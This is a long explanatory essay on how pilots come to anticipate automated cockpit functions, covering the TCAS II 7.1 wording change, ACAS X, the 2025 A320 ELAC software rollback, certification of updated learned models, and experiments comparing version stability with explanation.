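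The instruction was common because of how air traffic control separates aircraft. Suppose one aircraft is climbing quickly to 25,000 feet while another descends to 26,000. Both will level off in time, but TCAS does not have their clearances, so it may predict a collision and instruct the climbing pilot to climb more slowly. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that this instruction accounted for nearly two-thirds of all resolution advisories in European airspace.

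Some pilots did the opposite and climbed or descended faster. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, found as many as 23 incorrect responses a year. This is not an error rate, because it doesn't account for how often pilots heard the instruction. The software's behaviour was repeatable, and the display showed the correct rate of climb or descent. Pilots may have expected an urgent collision warning to require a stronger manoeuvre, as "climb" and "descend" do, though the incident counts cannot confirm this.

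Version 7.1 of TCAS II replaced the instruction with "Level off, level off". EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) tells pilots to reduce their vertical speed to zero promptly, without waiting to reach the next flight level. Pilots hear the same words whether the advisory is the first in an encounter or a weaker one issued after the danger has eased. They therefore had one target rate to remember instead of four.

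Version 7.1 also reverses its advice more readily when two aircraft are climbing or descending together within 100 feet of each other vertically. In this situation, version 7.0 sometimes failed to reverse an advisory that had stopped working. FlightGlobal describes an analysis that found eight more such events in Europe over five years, in all of which the aircraft avoided a collision only by chance. Pilots could hear the change to "Level off" at any time, but they would notice the new reversal logic only in a very rare encounter.

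IFALPA's *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation, explained the new instruction and gave the European deadlines of March 2012 for new aircraft and December 2015 for existing ones. For the more than three years between those deadlines, a pilot who changed aircraft could still encounter either version. The NBAA (2012), which represents business aviation in the US, told operators to review the main changes before flying with the new version.

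Version 7.1 made a function easier for pilots to use. Its engineers knew exactly which words they had changed and why, and could describe the correct response in one sentence. A retrained traffic advisory might keep all its old words but use them in different encounters, so its engineers could explain much less in a similar leaflet. The available counts of wrong responses predate the update, so they do not show how much the new wording helped.

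### Computer-optimised alerts in ACAS X

ACAS X is closer to a learned function, because a computer optimised its tables of scores. Engineers supplied a model of how aircraft move and assigned penalties to collisions, unnecessary alerts and changes of advice. The computer then calculated each score as follows:

score(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × best score(s′)

Here s is the current situation, a is a possible advisory, and R is the immediate reward, which is negative for a penalty. P is the probability that the next situation will be s′, and the sum covers all possible next situations. An advisory can therefore score well because it leads to better choices a few seconds later.

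A small change to one penalty can affect advice in many places. If engineers doubled the penalty for unnecessary alerts and ran the optimisation again, the system would tend to wait longer to alert in uncertain encounters, and might choose a different advisory when it did. Retraining a network can have similar side effects.

The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, keeps the displays and vocabulary of TCAS II. Its designers aimed for fewer unnecessary alerts, especially in routine encounters such as two aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart. The alerts differ mainly in their timing and in which advisory the system selects. TCAS II relies largely on fixed thresholds for the time left until the closest approach, about 15 to 35 seconds depending on altitude, but ACAS X has no single threshold that pilots could learn as a rough guide, as they could with TCAS II.

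Crews already know how to respond, because an instruction to climb means the same in both systems. Existing TCAS training largely carries over, and instructors can add a briefing on the differences. This training and briefing prepare pilots to obey an alert but not to predict one. Apparently no one has published a comparison of how well pilots anticipate the two systems' alerts, or a detailed account of how airlines have prepared crews for the change.

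Replacing TCAS II with ACAS X is also a single change between two systems that engineers have studied for years, so it cannot show what would happen if a manufacturer issued new tables every six months. The neural versions of ACAS Xu are research models, so they add no service experience.

### The A320's return to earlier software

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. According to the US investigators' preliminary account, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), the aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency, reports that the drop lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected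 it. The drop likely happened while control was switching from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) to another.

Airbus found that version L104 of the ELAC software was vulnerable to solar flares on one type of computer. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. On 28 November, Airbus told airlines in *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. EASA and the FAA made this mandatory the same day. The US investigation was still open in January 2026, and investigators described the software design only as a possible contributing factor.

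Around 6,000 aircraft needed attention, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of 2,007 US-registered aircraft were affected. The work took about three hours per aircraft.

#### What pilots lost with L104

L104 also changed how the aircraft behaved after certain failures. An A320 usually flies in "normal law", in which the computers stop the pilot from stalling or exceeding other limits. Some failures put it into "alternate law", which has fewer of these protections. Airbus's *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) describes two improvements in L104.

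| Situation | Before L104 | With L104 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate law, flaps and slats retracted | No limit on raising the nose | A limit that varies with altitude |
| Both yaw dampers or both flight augmentation computers lost | Protections lost; display shows "ALTN LAW" | Protections kept but less effective; display still shows "ALTN LAW" |

The return to L103+ removed both improvements. A pilot who had learned about L104 might expect the computers to limit a pull on the stick when they no longer would. The pilot could not tell the difference from the message "ALTN LAW", because it appeared with either version.

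Airbus' decision to keep that message in L104 probably reduced the risk. A pilot who relied on the message and assumed that the protections were gone would be correct with L103+ and cautious with L104. If the message had indicated that the protections were available, a return to L103+ would have been more dangerous. A manufacturer could do the same for a learned function by promising pilots only the behaviour that every installed version provides.

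The deadline for changing the software came before the deadlines for updating the manuals. Airbus' alert required the new installation before the next flight, but allowed up to a month after an airline reported the work for flight operations documents to be amended. Airbus also sent operators a separate notice on flight operations on 29 November. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) later required airlines to amend the flight manual by 29 July 2026, eight months after the return to L103+ became mandatory, unless they had already done so. Fixing the software first made sense because the vulnerability could damage the aircraft's structure. But for a time, some pilots may have had documents that described protections their aircraft no longer had.

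The fleet may still have been mixed after the return, because some older aircraft could apparently keep L104. Airbus' original alert listed all A320neo models with L104, but it listed older models only if they had certain wingtips or a system that reduces loads on the wing. Airbus had already accepted mixed fleets when it promoted these updates, arguing that the safety benefits outweighed any inconsistency. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2026) no longer lists L104 as an upgrade.

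No public report describes a pilot being misled by the return to L103+. The failures in which the versions behave differently are rare, so pilots may have had few opportunities to be misled. The injuries on the JetBlue flight came from an uncommanded movement, not from a pilot's mistaken expectation.

The case is more useful as evidence about testing. In a notice about its directive, EASA describes the problem as a susceptibility introduced by a software update. Engineers who compared L103+ and L104 on computers undisturbed by radiation could have confirmed every intended change without discovering that radiation affected the two versions differently. Comparing two neural networks on recorded encounters would have the same limitation.

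The authorities could act quickly because airlines had an approved earlier version to reinstall. Manufacturers could keep old weights for the same purpose. But pilots who had adapted to the new model would have to adapt again, and the old model might lack training on newer traffic.

An earlier Department of Transportation directive on this computer required version L97+ in order to improve detection of blocked angle-of-attack sensors and prevent the protections from activating by mistake. The directive it replaced had required a flight manual revision as well as new ELACs. An authority can therefore require new information for pilots along with new software when it considers the information necessary for safety.

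### Rules for repeated model updates

A manufacturer that updates a learned function every year would go through these reviews far more often than Airbus or Boeing did in the cases above. The strictest arrangement is to approve every version from scratch, with a full set of tests and a new evaluation of pilot training. Pilots would benefit from infrequent changes, but they would also fly with known faults for longer.

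If models were retrained on the ground in planned batches, each version would still need approval, but the work would be more routine and the effort would be in proportion to the change, as the FAA wants. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, propose a cycle in which engineers monitor a function in operation, reconsider its requirements and develop an improved version. They combine EASA's development process for machine learning with DevOps, the software industry's practice of continuous development and release. They acknowledge that aircraft hardware cannot change as often as software, and note that two earlier reports by EASA and Daedalean left changes after certification for future work.

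*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) similarly proposes adding drift detection and oversight of retraining to existing certification. It finds that practical guidance for the period after a system enters service is still vague or depends on developers and operators. Both papers offer frameworks for engineers but don't show that pilots can keep up with regular updates. Releasing updates in batches could help pilots if airlines timed the batches with recurrent simulator training.

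#### Changes agreed in advance

A US medical device manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan to get permission for future updates when it gets permission for the original device. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. For AI-enabled devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release, without a new application, any update that stays within the plan.

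The law allows the FDA to require labelling that users need as the device changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The agency's non-binding guidance also recommends telling users that updates may change the device's performance, and revising the labelling after an update to summarise what changed and how well the device now performs.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, but changes the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial. The instructions for use must describe these planned changes to the system and its performance.

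The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply directly to aircraft equipment, but EU lawmakers must take its technical requirements into account when they write aviation rules. Those requirements cover instructions for use, while the exemption from a new assessment is in a different part of the Act. Aviation rules could therefore include the duty to inform users without the easier route for updates.

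| Arrangement | Check on each update | Information for users |
|---|---|---|
| Full re-approval in aviation | Complete assurance of the new version | Revised manual where necessary, and any differences training |
| Planned batches in aviation | Assurance in proportion to the change | The same |
| US medical-device plan | Manufacturer's tests under the agreed protocol | Labelling that the FDA requires; guidance recommends a summary of the change |
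| EU AI Act, for planned changes | No new conformity assessment | Description of the planned changes in the instructions |

None of these arrangements clearly requires a manufacturer to tell users which situations now produce different answers. Aviation comes close, because pilots must learn about a change once reviewers recognise it as an operational difference. But reviewers can only recognise changes that the manufacturer has found and described. An FDA summary might include a rise in accuracy from 95% to 96%, which would not help a doctor or a pilot anticipate the next output. Instructions written under the AI Act before an update can describe the kind of change to expect, but which answers will change is usually unknown until after retraining.

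Plans agreed in advance could also let small changes accumulate. Suppose an authority allowed any update to the traffic advisory that changed no more than 1% of its answers. After ten such updates, the answers could differ from the original version's in up to 10% of encounters. If each update was too small to require training, a pilot who trained on the original would have received no warning. To prevent this, the plan could also limit how much each new version differs from the one pilots last trained on.

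## Arguments and comparative studies: whether stability can replace explanation

Limiting how far new versions of a function may drift protects what pilots have learned about it. This is useful only if pilots can learn enough about the function from experience. Some philosophers argue that people can justifiably rely on a system nobody can explain if it has proved reliable, but aviation authorities also want explanations. Researchers have tested parts of this disagreement, mostly outside aviation.

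### The substitution claim

The claim is that if a function is frozen and deterministic, and each new version behaves as the old one did, pilots can learn to anticipate it well enough without knowing how it works. On this view, explanations may still be useful, but pilots can do without them.

"Well enough" needs a measure. If g(x) is the output a pilot expects in situation x, and f(x) is what the function then does, the pilot's success at anticipation is

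P[g(x) = f(x)]

An average over all situations can be misleading. If the invented traffic advisory shows "no action" in 98% of encounters, a pilot who always expects "no action" will be right 98% of the time but never foresee a turn. The claim could therefore be true of ordinary encounters but not of the rare ones that matter most.

### The case for relying on stable behaviour

Medicine offers the best-known examples of reliance without explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without being sure why it works. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons once theorized that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually refuted this.

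*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies this kind of reasoning to medical AI. Under its "computational reliabilism", a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm produces trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence comes from tests against known answers, robustness checks, the algorithm's past successes and failures, and expert judgement. An aircraft manufacturer could supply the same kinds of evidence for a frozen model, and would lose some of it whenever the model changed.

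They also doubt that explanations solve the problem. A heatmap or decision tree meant to show how a network reached its answer usually comes from a second program, and the user has no independent reason to believe that program either. The traffic advisory might print "closing 300 knots" under "turn left" when the network had responded to distance. Engineers can check stability more directly, by running two versions on the same encounters and counting the differences. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have many competing measures of whether an explanation is correct, and no standard that applies across settings.

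Pilots already use equipment they cannot explain. Few could say how a satellite receiver calculates a position, and crews follow collision-avoidance advice without knowing the scores behind it. Durán and Jongsma make the same point about doctors, who take responsibility for using MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work. Some experimental evidence also supports this. The F-15 test pilot got used to a jammed tail surface, and players of Bansal's assembly-line game learned where Marvin failed, although nobody had given them a rule.

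This is a good argument for trusting a function's output, but trusting an output is different from predicting it. Part of Durán and Jongsma's definition of opacity is that if someone paused an opaque algorithm, no human could predict its later states. A doctor reading a scan doesn't need to predict the result, because it arrives before the doctor has to act, but a pilot planning an approach may need to know in advance whether the traffic advisory will call for a turn.

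Their position on transparency is also less settled than the title of their paper suggests. They write that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. They also accept that a doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. In a reply in the same journal, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, beginning with this gap between belief and action.

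The comparison with familiar equipment also has a weakness. According to the FAA, conventional safety assurance assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of a system. Pilots who can't explain their collision-avoidance system rely on a manual and a training course prepared by people who know its logic, but there may be nobody who knows a neural network's logic well enough to write a manual for it.

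### The case for explanation

EASA calls explainability a key property that any safety-related AI system should have. For operational users, it lists the purposes of explanations as anticipation, building trust, and understanding the system's actions and decisions. Explanations need only "contribute to" these purposes, so users could also learn to anticipate the system through experience, and the list does not directly contradict the substitution claim. But EASA does not suggest that a frozen model could do without explanations because its behaviour is steady.

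The same table gives a longer list of needs for developers, certifiers and investigators, including finding the model's boundaries and the areas where it performs poorly. EASA does not list this among pilots' needs, though a pilot deciding whether to override a function could use that information. The agency also accepts that it may not always be possible to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective. The applicant may then have to deal with the remaining risk another way.

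The substitution claim is harder to defend when the FAA wants pilots to understand malfunctions. The agency also warns against treating AI as a person, because a system that automates a human task has modes and malfunctions "notably different" from a human's. A pilot who had watched the traffic advisory behave like a sensible colleague in 200 encounters would naturally expect it to stay sensible when a sensor fails. Stable behaviour makes that mistake more likely, because nearly everything the pilot has seen is normal operation.

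#### Models that pilots could work out for themselves

According to Durán and Jongsma, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the strongest position against black boxes and would replace them with interpretable models in sensitive fields such as medicine. Durán and Jongsma's objection to heatmaps does not apply to interpretable models, because people can read them without a second program to explain them.

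A points system is about the simplest such model. Engineers could fit one to the same data as the traffic advisory's network, with this result:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Traffic within 3 nautical miles | 2 |
| Closing faster than 200 knots | 1 |
| Within 20 degrees of the nose | 1 |

If the score is three or more, the function advises a turn away from the traffic. An airliner 2 miles away, 10 degrees to the right and closing at 300 knots scores four, so the pilot can expect "turn left". A drone at the same distance and bearing but closing at 60 knots scores three, so the advice is the same. The pilot can work this out on the ground, even without having encountered a drone in flight.

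Retraining would also be easier to explain. If new data reduced the first condition to one point, the airliner would score three and the drone two. The airline could tell pilots in one sentence that the function no longer advises a turn for slow traffic, which it could not do for a network with ten thousand changed weights.

However, many functions, such as recognising a runway sign in a camera image, do not fit into a short table of points. Durán and Jongsma ask whether insisting on interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI. The answer depends on the task. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) cites several studies in which simple, transparent models were as accurate as complex ones. Where that holds, a manufacturer has little reason to give pilots an opaque model. The argument is much weaker for interpreting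 camera images, which is among the more likely uses of machine learning in a cockpit.

### How often a pilot meets a rare situation

Learning from experience takes encounters, and each change of version may make earlier ones less useful. If a situation arises on a fraction p of flights, the chance of meeting it at least once in n flights is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the result for a situation that arises once in 1,000 flights and a pilot who makes 200 flights a year.

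| Time between versions | Flights | Meets it at least once | Meets it at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Two years | 400 | 33% | 6% |
| Ten years | 2,000 | 86% | 59% |

The pilot would need almost 3,000 flights, or 15 years, to have a 95% chance of encountering the situation at least once. Even that may not be enough, since one encounter rarely reveals a pattern. If a version lasted two years, two pilots in three would never see the situation in that version, and their expectations about it would be guesses based on other encounters.

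The figures are for the worst case, in which each update makes earlier experience worthless. If four successive six-month versions all handle the situation the same way, an encounter with any of them is as useful as one with the latest, and the figure returns to 33%. This is the strongest practical argument for version stability, but the pilot still has to know that the updates did not change how the system handles this situation.

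Rare situations are also common when taken together. Suppose there are 200 different kinds, each arising independently once in 1,000 flights. The pilot will meet at least one of them on about 18% of flights. The pilot will have seen about 19 kinds after six months and 66 after two years, so even after two years, the next rare situation has a two-in-three chance of being new to the pilot.

#### Simulators and shared reports

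An airline can replace some of the missing experience with training. If instructors showed each pilot 20 of the 200 situations each year in a simulator, the pilot would have seen about 93 after two years, including those met in flight. With a new version every six months, the figure would be 28. These totals understate the benefit, because instructors can choose the most dangerous situations first. But they can only choose from situations that somebody has found, and a retrained model may have new ones.

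Pilots can also learn from each other. An airline with 100,000 flights a year would meet a situation that arises once in 1,000 flights about 100 times a year, or 50 times during the six months a version is in use. If crews reported only a tenth of those 50, the airline would still have five reports. Frozen weights make this possible, but each report would have to record which version was on board to be useful after an update.

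The weak point is that crews may not notice anything to report. A wrong "no action" may go unnoticed because the other aircraft turned away in time, and different crews may describe the same kind of event differently. Someone with access to the recorded inputs would have to work out what the cases had in common.

Both replies also change the claim, because a pilot who learns from an instructor or a bulletin that the function "turns left for slow traffic dead ahead" has received a kind of explanation. It describes what the function does but not how the network does it. A more defensible version of the substitution claim would be that pilots of a stable function need a good description of its behaviour but no account of its workings. That version depends less on whether each pilot happens to encounter rare events and more on how thoroughly the manufacturer has explored the model.

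### Experiments on predicting a model

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people try to predict a model's output before they see it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four such experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, people estimated the prices a model would predict for New York apartments. One group saw the formula of a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another saw the formula of a model that used eight. Two more groups used the same models as black boxes. Everyone had first seen the model's prices for ten other apartments, and the rounded prices were identical in all four groups.

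This comes close to a test of the substitution claim, because the black-box groups had a perfectly stable model but no explanation of it. The people who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's prices better than anyone else, so stability alone was less useful than a short explanation, at least after ten examples. But those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than even the black-box groups, so a complete and correct explanation can apparently be worse than none. The researchers suspect that the detail overwhelmed them.

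A second experiment with lower prices gave the same pattern. Both experiments used linear formulas, which are far simpler than a neural network. The benefit of the short formula therefore shows what pilots could gain from a model like the points system, but it is little evidence about a network with a heatmap attached.

Baer and colleagues tested something closer to that. They showed 200 people a wavy line with part of it highlighted, and asked whether a simulated AI would put it in class A or class B. Under a fixed rule, a hidden peak meant A and a hidden valley meant B, and the highlighting was supposed to show where to look. The researchers varied how much of the highlighted area covered the right place. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it, where guessing would get 50% right.

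| Overlap of highlighting with the right place | Correct predictions | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Fully correct explanations helped some people predict very well, but others stayed near 50% accuracy. When the highlighting was 30% wrong, nobody scored above 75%. The difference in scores between 100% and 85% correct explanations was too uncertain to interpret.

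People in the bottom two rows learned almost nothing from 20 examples with feedback, even though the rule stayed stable throughout. This counts against the substitution claim, but less than it seems to. The study had no group without highlighting, and the bad highlighting may have led people away from a pattern they would otherwise have found. The researchers had also deliberately hidden the pattern among random peaks and valleys of similar size.

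Some participants predicted well while describing the wrong rule, which is consistent with the substitution claim that people can anticipate what a system will do without being able to explain it. An examiner who asked pilots only to describe how a function works might therefore misjudge which of them can predict its behavior.

#### Randomness compared with explanation

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) comes nearest to comparing steady behaviour with explanation. In the study, 200 people saw 20 restaurant reviews, each with a program's verdict on whether the mood was positive or negative, and then predicted the verdicts on new reviews. Because the program treated contractions differently, it judged "I do not like it!" to be negative but "Wasn't good..." to be positive. Some people saw only the verdicts. Others also saw which words had mattered, shown as coloured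 highlighting or bar charts. For two further groups, the researchers added random noise to the program's scores for words.

Noise made people's predictions significantly worse, but the explanations made no significant difference to them. Taken at face value, this favours stability over explanation.

Part of this result was inevitable, however, because even someone who knows a program completely will sometimes mispredict an output that is partly random. The experiment therefore shows that people need repeatable behaviour to anticipate what a program will do, which few would dispute, but not that repeatable behaviour is enough. Only about 50 people saw each type of explanation, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Nobody with the noisy program saw explanations, so it remains unknown whether explanations would have made up for some of the loss.

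Participants did not notice that the noisy program was harder to predict. On average they rated their ability to predict the program at 5.4 out of 7, and the noise did not lower the ratings. Highlighted words led to higher ratings than bar charts with the same information, but did not improve the predictions. Across all participants, the correlation between the ratings and actual success was only 0.05, although a modest link appeared in a statistical model that allowed for trust and other factors. People who trusted the program more predicted it less well.

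Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own reading of the reviews and mistook it for knowledge of the program. Pilots could make the same mistake with a traffic advisory, because they have their own opinion about when to turn. An airline would then learn very little from asking them whether an updated function "feels predictable". It would have to ask them to predict what the function will do and score their predictions.

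The timing of the explanations may account for some of the differences between these experiments. People who saw the apartment formula or the highlighted line could use it before making each prediction. In the restaurant experiment, the explanations came with the earlier verdicts, and people had to apply what they had learned to new reviews. Most cockpit explanations would likewise appear with the advice. A display that showed which aircraft the system weighted most heavily, before it gave any advice, might better help pilots anticipate the advice.

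Researchers have run similar tests on language models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour. The predicting models could also learn a good deal from the questions and answers alone. This fits the view that experience and explanation each contribute something, but the predictors were computers, which, unlike people, do not tire or forget examples.

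#### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to compare version stability directly with explanation. Schuff and colleagues varied randomness within one version. The Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Baer groups varied the explanation and kept the model fixed. Bansal's group changed the model and offered no explanations.

A direct test would need four groups that first learn the same function. Two would then continue with it and two would get a retrained version, and in each pair one group would see explanations. Everyone would predict each output before seeing it. If explanations mattered more than stability, the group with explanations and the retrained version would soon predict better than the group with the original version and no explanations. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group were enough to detect a difference of about nine percentage points. Recruiting 200 airline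 pilots is harder than recruiting 200 volunteers online, which may be one reason why nobody has run this test.

### The MAHALO trials with air traffic controllers

The best aviation evidence comes from air traffic controllers, not pilots. MAHALO, a European research project, asked whether an AI adviser should solve problems as the controller would or explain its own solutions. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) describes the main trials. In these, 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, and 32 provided usable data.

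Each controller first resolved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they received advice on two of those conflicts, each shown nine times. The advice matched the controller's own earlier solutions, the group's average, or an optimised solution that ignored human preferences. It came with one of three amounts of information: a line showing the new heading, the line and a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or the line, the diagram and a sentence of text.

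Controllers sometimes agreed more with advice that matched their own style, but not always. In both Swedish scenarios, they agreed more with personal advice than with at least one of the alternatives. In one Italian scenario, they preferred the optimised advice and changed its separation between aircraft by an average of only 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for the personal advice. Weaknesses in the personal models partly explain this inconsistency. There were too few data to train the models properly, so the researchers built them from patterns in each controller's solutions. Most controllers, however, had not solved the same conflict the same way each time.

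An earlier project, MUFASA, avoided this problem by replaying controllers' own past solutions in a form they could not recognise. Its sixteen controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice and responded to it faster.

The amount of information had no overall effect in MAHALO, though if anything, more of it made controllers less favourable. Westin and colleagues think this was because the diagram and text showed the separation the system was aiming for, so controllers could compare it with their own preference. In one Italian scenario with the most information, controllers whose preferences were close to the optimised advice typically left its separation unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.57 miles. That is a reasonable use of an explanation, even though it lowered acceptance.

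Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) conclude in the project's guidelines, *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, that transparency "is not required" as long as the system does the right thing. They consider it most valuable when human and machine disagree. They also argue that people working with automated agents often need them to behave consistently, and that in urgent situations a controller would rather have any workable solution than study the reasons for it.

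The trials did not test the substitution claim, although their conclusion sounds like support for it. The researchers measured acceptance, agreement, workload, response time and whether controllers felt they understood, but did not ask them to predict the next piece of advice. No model was updated during the trials. The phrase "as long as the system is doing the right thing" also assumes that someone can tell whether it is. A controller with a radar picture and a minute to think often can, but a pilot who gets "turn left" in cloud may have no way of checking. *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, from the EU's research information service CORDIS, reports that the controllers were open to using the system but less keen to base decisions on its output without inspecting it first.

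MAHALO suggests a way for users to anticipate a function without long experience or an explanation. If the function usually does what the user would do, the user can predict it by asking "what would I do here?" This works from the first day and could keep working through many updates, provided each new version follows the same professional practices. It fails where the function departs from human practice, and the FAA's warning about malfunctions fully applies to it.

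### What stability and explanation can do for each purpose

#### Routine anticipation

For everyday situations, stability is probably enough. If a situation arises on one flight in ten, a pilot who makes 200 flights a year will meet it about 20 times, with prompt feedback in many cases. Even if a version stays in service for only six months, the pilot has about ten chances to learn how it behaves. An explanation may speed up the learning if it is as short as the two-feature formula. The main risk comes just after an update, when a short notice describing the change would help experienced pilots more than a permanent explanation on the display.

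#### Rare events

Stability fails here because most pilots will never have seen the event, as the exposure figures show. A short rule would help because it covers cases nobody has met. A heatmap probably would not, since it explains one output at a time. If a large network has no short rule, neither stability nor explanation is enough. Manufacturers can then restrict the function so that a simple guarantee holds in every case, such as never advising a turn towards the nearest traffic. They can prove or enforce that guarantee with separate software. Pilots could rule out some advice even if they could not predict what the function would advise.

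#### Detecting failure

Steady behaviour helps pilots notice faults, because a pilot who knows what the advisory normally does can treat a surprise as a sign that something has broken. Updates make that sign less reliable. Suppose a sensor fault changes the advice in 0.1% of encounters, and a retrained version changes it in 5%. For a pilot who knew the old version perfectly, almost every surprise before the update would have meant a fault. After the update, only about one surprise in 50 would, and the pilot would soon learn to ignore surprises.

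But stability does not help with faults that were present from the start or that leave the output looking normal. If the range sensor always reads 5% too far, the pilot will come to regard late warnings as normal. Showing the crew the inputs the function is using helps, because they can compare them with another source. If the display shows "Traffic right" and the crew can see the aircraft on the left, they will notice the fault at once. Explanations of the network's reasoning are less dependable, because they can be wrong without looking wrong. In Baer's experiment, the misleading highlights looked just like the correct ones, and people's ratings of the explanations matched their success only when the explanations were fully correct.

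#### Judging when to override

Both fall furthest short here. A pilot needs to know whether the function is wrong now, but experience with a stable function can teach only where it has been wrong before, as it taught Bansal's players.

In the apartment experiments, explanations widened that gap. The models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula, including the amount added per bathroom, corrected this mistake less than people with a black box. Two changes seemed to help. When participants wrote down their own estimate before seeing any model, those with a visible formula corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. When participants saw an on-screen note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of the visible formula practically disappeared.

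In a cockpit, the second change would be a warning from a monitor outside the model that the current encounter is unlike those in the training data. It would direct the pilot's attention to the cases where neither past behaviour nor a plausible reason is a safe guide. Forming an independent judgement first is harder in an aircraft. A pilot planning a descent has time for it, but one who has 24 seconds before the traffic arrives does not. For advice that urgent, the procedure has to specify before the flight when the pilot should override it.
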